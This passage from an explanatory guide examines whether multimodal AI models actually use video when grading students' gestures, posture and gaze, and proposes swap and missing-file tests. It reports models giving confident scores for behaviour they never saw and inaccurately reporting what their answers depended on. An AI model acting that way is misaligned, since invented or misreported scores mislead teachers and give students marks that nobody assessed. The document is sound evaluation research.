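A model can also answer without using a picture it received. This is harder to detect, because the model did have a relevant picture and its answer may be right. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes its input and produces an answer.

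They first collected answers to the same questions with and without the picture. If the answers were the same and used similar words, they labelled the answer with the picture as mirage-like. If the model had said without the picture that it could not answer, they labelled the answer with the picture as not mirage-like. They then tested whether a simple classifier could predict this label from the activations recorded when the picture was present.

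On questions about radiology images, the activation-based classifier was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 62% and 59%. The activations therefore contained some information about mirage-like answers that the wording did not, but not enough to judge an individual answer reliably.

A version of the classifier that used the change in activations when the picture was added reached 97% and 96%. It had a considerable advantage, because the labels also came from comparing answers with and without the picture.

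Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that does not match the real one and answers from that. A model scoring a talk might likewise give a high gesture score because the speech is well written, or because it internally represents a typical lively speaker. They present this distinction as a hypothesis because they did not test whether changing the model's activations changed its answers. Their labels are also uncertain, because an answer that stays the same without the picture may still have depended on the picture when it was there.

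### Asking the model what it used

Would it help to ask the model whether it based a score on the video? In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested how well ten models, including the mid-2026 models GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could report what their answers depended on. None of the tasks involved video, and the main tests ran without extended reasoning.

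In one task, the models assigned genres to 300 films from a plot summary, a poster or both. A model that had only the summary gave its answer, predicted what it would answer if it also had the poster, and stated whether the summary was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the poster and compared the new answer with the prediction. They repeated the test with the poster first and the summary second.

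The models typically predicted a change for 9.6% of the films, but their answers changed for 70.1%. The 70.1% figure is high partly because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change and the two answers came from different prompts. When both answers came from the same simple prompt, the eight open models still changed their answers for about 61% of the films.

When the models labelled their input insufficient, they were usually right, since extra input changed about 78% of those answers. But they applied this label to only about 14% of the answers that changed. A model given only a transcript might therefore label it sufficient for a gesture score that would change if the video were added.

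The models were also often wrong about what their earlier answers depended on. With both inputs available, they reported in 77% of cases that the plot summary alone would have led to the same answer, but it actually did so in 45%. These reports understated how much the picture mattered, whereas a mirage overstates the role of a missing picture, so neither kind of statement is reliable without checking.

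A task with questions about driving scenes gave a more favourable result. Human annotators had marked which camera view contained the evidence for each answer, and the researchers divided the six views into two sets of three. When the models named one set as decisive, it was the set with the evidence 97.3% of the time. The task had only 55 questions, and a model can name the right camera without having relied on it. Still, asking a model where the evidence is may be more useful than asking whether it has enough.

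The newest leading models may produce fewer mirages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests of whether a model invents content when inputs are missing. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news report reposted on a blog, gives honesty rates between 84.8% and 93.8% for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 on what appear to be the same tests. If they are the same, the two models failed 6% to 15% of the time, well below the Stanford figures, although the Stanford tests used different questions.

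Published safety tests do not always cover this problem. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that include images, not how it responds when an image is missing. Results for models from the first half of 2026 also do not establish how GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would respond to a rubric without a video.

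### Fifty-eight knots

*Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* (2025), published in *BMC Medical Education*, shows how hard it can be to interpret suspicious scores afterwards. The study used recordings of 196 medical students at a Turkish university who took a practical exam in one of four skills. Three human raters scored each student, one live and two from the video. GPT-4o (through ChatGPT) and Gemini 1.5 Flash received the same videos and checklists.

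Tying a square knot depends on small hand movements, so it is a useful comparison for gesture. The checklist had nine steps, each worth up to two points. The table gives the study's totals for the 58 students who tied knots.

| Rater | Mean out of 18 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Second expert, from video | 8.33 | 7.0 |
| First expert, from video | 10.55 | 5.8 |
| Examiner, live | 12.45 | 5.9 |
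| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.03 | 3.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.10 | 0.9 |

The human raters differed by up to four points on average, but they all found large differences between students, while ChatGPT found almost none. Its scores for individual steps are even more uniform. It gave all 58 students full marks for checking the tightness of the knot, while the three human averages for this step were between 0.74 and 0.95 out of 2. ChatGPT deducted few points overall, mostly on two of the nine steps.

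One possible explanation is that ChatGPT never received usable video. It would then have had only a checklist, a statement that a medical student was performing the skill, and perhaps some sound. Near-perfect marks for everyone would be a reasonable guess for students who had practised for an exam, and the small differences between their marks could be random.

ChatGPT may instead have received the video and scored it leniently. Because no score can exceed 18, leniency brings most scores close together near the maximum.

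Weak perception would produce much the same scores. If the model could make out two hands and a string but not how the string crossed, it might have given full marks whenever a student seemed to be tying a knot. The researchers mention lenient marking, difficulty detecting subtle errors and the possibility that the model hallucinated hand movements. More than one of these explanations could be true.

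The results for the other skills are inconclusive on this question. The next table shows the average scores as percentages of the maximum, assuming each step is worth two points.

| Skill | Three human raters | ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Square knot | 58% | 89% |
| Basic life support | 82% | 85% |
| Intramuscular injection | 84% | 94% |
| Urinary catheterisation | 90% | 89% |

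The human averages vary widely between skills, while the models' averages stay between 85% and 94%. The models came closest to the human raters on the skills that students performed well. A program that gave everyone about 90% of the points would also come closest on those skills, without using any video, so the close match for catheterisation is not good evidence that the models followed the procedure.

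ChatGPT also gave students credit for things they apparently had not said. One step of the injection exam required students to ensure the patient's privacy, and they could meet this requirement just by saying that they were doing so. ChatGPT's average score for this step was 1.29 points above the human average. The maximum was 2, so the human average was at most 0.71. ChatGPT may not have received the audio, or it may have inferred from the checklist that the students said what was required.

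The published analysis cannot separate these explanations. The researchers did not run the models without the video, and they do not report whether the students whom ChatGPT marked slightly lower were also the weaker ones according to the human raters. Their two measures of agreement do not help either, because they rank the nine steps of the knot in nearly opposite orders. Checking the knot's tightness has the highest agreement on one measure and the lowest on the other. Both models are now old, but anyone who tests a newer one in the same way will have the same difficulty.

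### Why a model gives a number anyway

The exam instructions gave the models no correct way to score a step that was out of view. *Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* reports that, for catheterisation, a complete step earned 2 points, a hesitant or incomplete one 1, and a step the student did not perform 0. If a student's back hid their hands, a 0 would mean the student had left out the step, and a 1 or 2 would be a guess. Many presentation rubrics have the same gap. For example, the Public Speaking Competence Rubric has five levels for nonverbal behaviour but none for behaviour the rater could not see.

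The prompts also implied that a video was present. For each new student, they began with a message that the student's performance video would now be evaluated. This message resembles the line about attachments that raised mirage rates in the Stanford study, although nobody knows whether it affected these scores.

A transcript can make a model more likely to comment on behaviour it did not see. Assured, well-organised sentences make a comment about confident posture seem natural, even though words are a poor guide to movement. The invented comment then fits the rest of the feedback, and a teacher who remembers the talk as a good one has little reason to question it.

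Requiring a number is only one reason models score behaviour they did not see. The 200 Stanford questions were open-ended, so a model could have replied that there was no picture, but most replies did not. Adding a "not visible" option to a rubric is sensible but may not be enough. Most models in *SafeGesture* ignored a similar option, and the models that classified films seldom replied that they lacked information.

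Invented scores are also hard to notice in a class average. Suppose the uploads fail for five of 50 students, and the model gives each of them a 3 for gesture when a teacher would have given them 2.2 on average. The class average rises by only 0.08 points, so the gradebook looks normal even though five students have a mark for gestures that nobody assessed.

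## How to test whether a score depends on the video

A school can test whether a model's scores for gesture, posture and gaze depend on the video by changing the video and keeping everything else the same. The school needs a set of talks that people have already scored, and five versions of each talk.

### Five versions of each talk

| Version | What the model receives | A model that uses the video | A model that ignores the video |
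|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | The words, and a note that there is no video | Marks gesture, posture and gaze "not visible" | Gives much the same scores as for the full recording |
| Silent video | Pictures without sound or transcript | Ranks the speakers roughly as human raters do | Gives nearly everyone the same score, or scores unrelated to the human ones |
| Full recording | Video, transcript and, if the model accepts it, sound | Agrees with human raters better than it does from the transcript | Agrees no better than it does from the transcript |
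| Swapped video | One speaker's transcript with another speaker's silent video | Gives scores that follow the person in the picture | Gives scores that follow the words |
| Missing file | The transcript and the usual prompt, which mentions a video | Reports that the video is missing | Scores the talk as usual |

Most models will probably fall between the last two columns. A model may use the video for posture but not for gaze, so each rubric item needs its own result. Each version of each talk should go into a new session.

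The transcript-only and missing-file versions contain the same transcript, but the model is told that there is no video only in the transcript-only version. The mirage study suggests that a model can pass that version and fail the missing-file one, and in ordinary use nobody warns the model when an upload fails. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the pictures, and concluding that the model does not use the pictures if its answers barely change. For grading, the scores should be compared talk by talk, because two sets of scores can have the same average and spread even if nearly every student's score is different.

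The silent version must contain no words, so the researcher should crop out any slides behind the speaker and turn off automatic transcription, which can produce text even when nobody speaks. In *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026), a study of how well models understand humorous clips, the speech-recognition program Whisper produced a transcript for 54 of 138 clips that had no speech, mostly stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching".

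### Swapping the videos

In *SIGMA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model (not a language model) to estimate the severity of depression from the words, sound and video of interviews. They then swapped one input at a time between people in the test set, which shows how much the predictions depend on each input. Swapping the transcripts changed 81% to 82% of the predictions, swapping the video changed 5%, and swapping the sound changed none. The full model's estimates correlated at 0.995 with those of a text-only version.

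Part of that similarity comes from training, because the full model started from the text-only version and kept its text component fixed. The video input also consisted of facial measurements averaged over each utterance, which may have discarded most of the useful movement. The result shows that a system can accept video and barely use it, but it does not show that faces contain no information about depression.

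Some of a language model's scores will change between runs even if nothing is swapped. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro label home videos of young children. Depending on the set-up, 16% to 37% of the labels changed between identical runs, even at a temperature of zero. If a swap changes 30% of a model's scores, that may be only the usual variation, so the researcher should also score the unswapped versions twice to measure it.

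The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose a school takes the ten talks with the best human scores for posture and the ten with the worst, and swaps the videos between the two groups. It then compares each new score with the score for the same transcript and the speaker's own silent video. A model that uses the video should lower its posture scores for the transcripts of the ten best talks and raise them for the other ten. If the video has no effect on the scores, each change is equally likely to go either way, and 15 or more of 20 would go in the expected direction only about 2% of the time. Unchanged scores are excluded from this count, but many of them would also suggest that the video hardly matters.

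Posture and eye contact suit this test better than gesture. After a swap, the gestures fall on the wrong words, so a good model might reasonably mark down even an expressive speaker. The talks should also be similar in length. Tang and colleagues found that the number of utterances in an interview weakly predicted depression on its own, and that some video-only models seemed to work because they could detect the interview's length.

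The same test works for systems that convert movement into text. To test the system that Harsh and colleagues built, a researcher would swap the movement labels between students and leave the transcripts unchanged.

### How much the video adds

Swapping the video shows whether the score depends on it, but not whether the video makes the score more accurate. Testing accuracy requires a comparison with human scores.

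Suppose that a model's transcript-only scores correlate at 0.45 with the human scores, its full-recording scores correlate at 0.50 with them, and the two sets of model scores correlate at 0.90 with each other. (These numbers are invented.) The share of the variation in human scores that the two sets explain together is

R² = (r_T² + r_F² − 2 × r_T × r_F × r_TF) / (1 − r_TF²)

where r_T is the transcript-only correlation, r_F the full-recording correlation and r_TF the correlation between the two sets. This gives

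R² = (0.2025 + 0.25 − 0.405) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.0475 / 0.19 = 0.25

The transcript-only scores explain 0.45², or about 20%, of the variance. Adding the full-recording scores raises this to 25%, so the video adds about 5 percentage points. Four fifths of what the model explains was already available from the words, so someone who saw only the correlation of 0.50 might overestimate how much the model was judging movement.

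Even the 5 points may overstate what the pictures add. If the model scored the transcripts a second time, and the new scores also correlated at 0.45 with the human scores and at 0.90 with the first set, the two sets together would explain 21.3% of the variation in the human scores. That is about 1 point more than the first set alone, because some of the random variation cancels out. If the model also hears the recording, part of the gain may come from tone of voice. Scoring the sound and transcript without the pictures would separate the effect of tone from that of the pictures.

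The calculation needs a number for every transcript, so the researcher has to ask the model for a best guess where it would otherwise answer "not visible". These guesses may understate how well the model can score from the words, so any scores it gives in the missing-file version are a useful second baseline. The fairer comparison uses whichever baseline agrees better with the human scores.

Published comparisons of this kind give mixed results, though none concerns delivery scores. In *Can Multimodal LLMs 'See' Science Instruction?*, Shen, He and colleagues (2026) had models identify which of four teaching practices appeared in each of 113 clips from science lessons. Adding up to 30 frames to the transcript raised accuracy by about seven points (only eight clips) for InternVL3-78B, an open model, and by nearly four points for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lowered accuracy by one point for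 Qwen3-VL.

*MCIF* (2025) tested models on scientific talks with text, speech, video, or speech and video together. Adding video to speech often brought no benefit or made the results worse. The tasks were transcription, translation and answering questions, which depend mostly on the speaker's words, so the results are weak evidence about gesture. They are still a reason not to assume that more input improves a score.

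*EMMR* (2026) describes a system that assesses personality from recorded interviews. Removing the video raised the system's mean squared error from 0.171 to 0.246 on one dataset and from 0.150 to 0.217 on another. But a system designed for several inputs may do badly when one is missing, even if that input contained little information. Swapping the video for another one avoids this problem because the system still receives a video.

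### How many talks the test needs

A correlation from a small class is very imprecise. The usual 95% interval comes from converting the correlation to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96 / √(n − 3), and converting the results back. For an observed correlation of 0.50:

| Talks | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 38 | 0.21 to 0.71 |
| 70 | 0.30 to 0.66 |

With 20 talks, a researcher cannot tell whether the model is nearly useless or about as good as a trained rater. With 70, the researcher can rule out both extremes but still cannot establish that a correlation of 0.50 is better than one of 0.45. Because both sets of scores come from the same talks, the added-variance calculation is more sensitive than these intervals suggest. Even so, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 points requires roughly 125 talks.

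A school with one class should therefore start with the swap test and the missing-file test. Both compare each talk with itself, so differences between students add much less noise.

### Asking for observations first

A model can list what it observes, with start and end times, before giving a score. A teacher can check "looks down at notes, 1:12 to 1:20" in a few seconds, but would have to watch the whole talk to check "weak eye contact". It is less clear whether listing observations first also improves the score.

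The closest study of expert practice is *Towards Aligning Multimodal LLMs with Human Experts* (Shi and Choo, 2025), which used 25 videos of parents and children. Three speech-language pathologists, who assess how children communicate, judged joint attention, or sharing a focus with another person, from gaze, actions and vocal sounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro then described these three cues in each five-second segment, and two people checked every description. On average, about 86% to 88% of the descriptions of each cue were right, and all three descriptions were right in 81% of the segments.

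In a second step, GPT-4.1 read the descriptions, after people had corrected the errors, and rated joint attention as strong, moderate or poor. It matched the experts' majority rating in 45% of segments without examples and 64% with many examples. The majority rating was "moderate" in 76% of segments, so always answering "moderate" would have matched more often. Kappa rose from 0.10 to 0.26 with the examples, so the model had learned something about the experts' criteria. The experts themselves agreed poorly (0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance), so the model had no stable standard to match. The study did not score the same videos in one step, so it cannot show whether describing the videos first improved the ratings.

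Li and colleagues did make that comparison, on 43 home videos of 12 autistic and 31 typically developing children. In their two-step version, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a table of timed observations, and a second model call judged the table without the video. They then added stricter rules for observations and replaced the second call's judgment with a fixed formula. The last column below is the average of the two columns before it, so the larger group doesn't dominate.

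| Procedure | Accuracy | Autistic children identified | Typically developing children identified | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict directly from the video | 69% | 86% | 62% | 74% |
| The same, with examples and age norms | 66% | 92% | 56% | 74% |
| Observations first, then a verdict | 78% | 42% | 91% | 67% |
| Stricter rules for observations | 81% | 47% | 95% | 71% |
| Fixed formula instead of a model's verdict | 86% | 64% | 95% | 79% |

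Putting observations first raised accuracy by 12 points, but mainly because the system labelled more children as typically developing, and most of them were. Average accuracy across the two groups fell. It recovered only with the stricter rules and the formula, whose cut-offs Li and colleagues had set using the same children. With a more lenient cut-off, the full system would have made about the same errors as the direct verdict, so it may not be much better at telling the two groups apart. It was more consistent, however, labelling 74% of the videos correctly in all three runs, compared with 60% for the direct verdict.

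One of the stricter rules, which would suit presentations well, allowed the model to record a missing response only if there had been an occasion for one, such as a parent calling the child's name. A presentation rubric could likewise count missing eye contact only while the speaker's eyes are visible. The model also had to record typical behaviour, so that the table contained evidence on both sides. Presentations would need this too, because a list of only distracting mannerisms would make almost any speaker look bad.

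The system missed three autistic children in every run because their tables were nearly empty, and later steps could not recover the missing observations. A check of sampled observations must therefore also look for omissions. One person can check whether the listed cues occurred, while another watches randomly chosen moments for cues missing from the list. If 85 of 100 listed observations are right, the true share of correct observations is probably between 77% and 91%.

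The checker should also ask whether the observations justify the score. Shen and colleagues had two raters do this for 60 answers from the two most accurate models. InternVL3-78B classified more clips correctly than GPT-4o, but its evidence was weaker, averaging 2.40 out of 3 compared with GPT-4o's 2.67. Some correct answers rested on superficial evidence, such as the fact that a teacher asked students to explain something.

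A well-organised table can also look more authoritative than it is. Shi and Choo (2026), in *More Than 1v1*, showed such tables to three speech-language pathologists, who found the format familiar and readable. The pathologists did not treat the tables as a substitute for clinical judgement, because the model had no information about the child's history. They also worried about how parents would react to a label such as "Poor", and students might react just as badly.

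### "Not visible", human raters and speaker groups

Every nonverbal item needs a "not visible" option, for human raters as well as the model. The researcher should leave those cases out of the averages instead of counting them as zero. The researcher should also report how often the model uses the option, because a model could improve its apparent agreement by not scoring the difficult talks.

At least two people should score every talk independently before discussing it. Shen and colleagues' annotators agreed on labels together, which may have improved the labels but makes it impossible to measure how closely two people working separately would agree. A few raters could also score the videos without sound. If their posture scores differ greatly from those of raters who heard the talk, the words probably influenced the raters who heard them, and a model that follows the transcript would then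 get credit for being influenced in the same way.

The researcher should also report the average error and the correlation separately for each group of speakers, since the models that Licht tested matched human ratings less well for some groups than for others. Such differences are hard to measure when groups are small. If errors on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average error is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way for 40 men, and by about 0.8 points for six women.

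### Recordings that researchers could use

Those group sizes are the numbers of male and female undergraduates in SOPHIAS, the collection of student talks from Madrid. It is one of the better public sources for this test because its rubric has separate 1-to-5 scores for body language and eye contact. A researcher could also compare its timed behaviour labels with a model's observations.

Only 38 of the 46 individual talks include video of the presenter, because the other students did not agree to the recording. The classmates who score the talks change from one talk to the next, and only one teacher scores them, so the teacher's reliability can't be checked against a second teacher's scores. The listed files don't include transcripts, so the researcher would have to produce them from the audio.

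A later study, *Understanding Oral Presentations Through Audience Gaze* (Villegas, Becerra and colleagues, 2026), has more talks but the same weakness. It combined 39 SOPHIAS talks with 32 from the following year, again with one teacher's scores for each. It used one audience member's eye movements to predict a combined score for body expression, eye contact and holding attention, and reached a correlation of 0.60. The public SOPHIAS release does not include the 32 newer talks.

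Two other collections, both listed in Becerra and colleagues' comparison of datasets, fall short. A public-speaking corpus has human delivery scores but only 17 speakers, and a lecture collection has more than 180 hours of video but only ten lecturers and no delivery scores. The German school talks that Sümer and colleagues studied come closer to what the test requires, because they have four independent raters and separate nonverbal items.

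Privacy rules can also restrict the choice of model. The SOPHIAS videos show students' faces, and the data agreement prohibits sharing the recordings or anything extracted from them. Sending the videos to a company's model might break that agreement, so a researcher should ask the university first or run an open model on a local computer.
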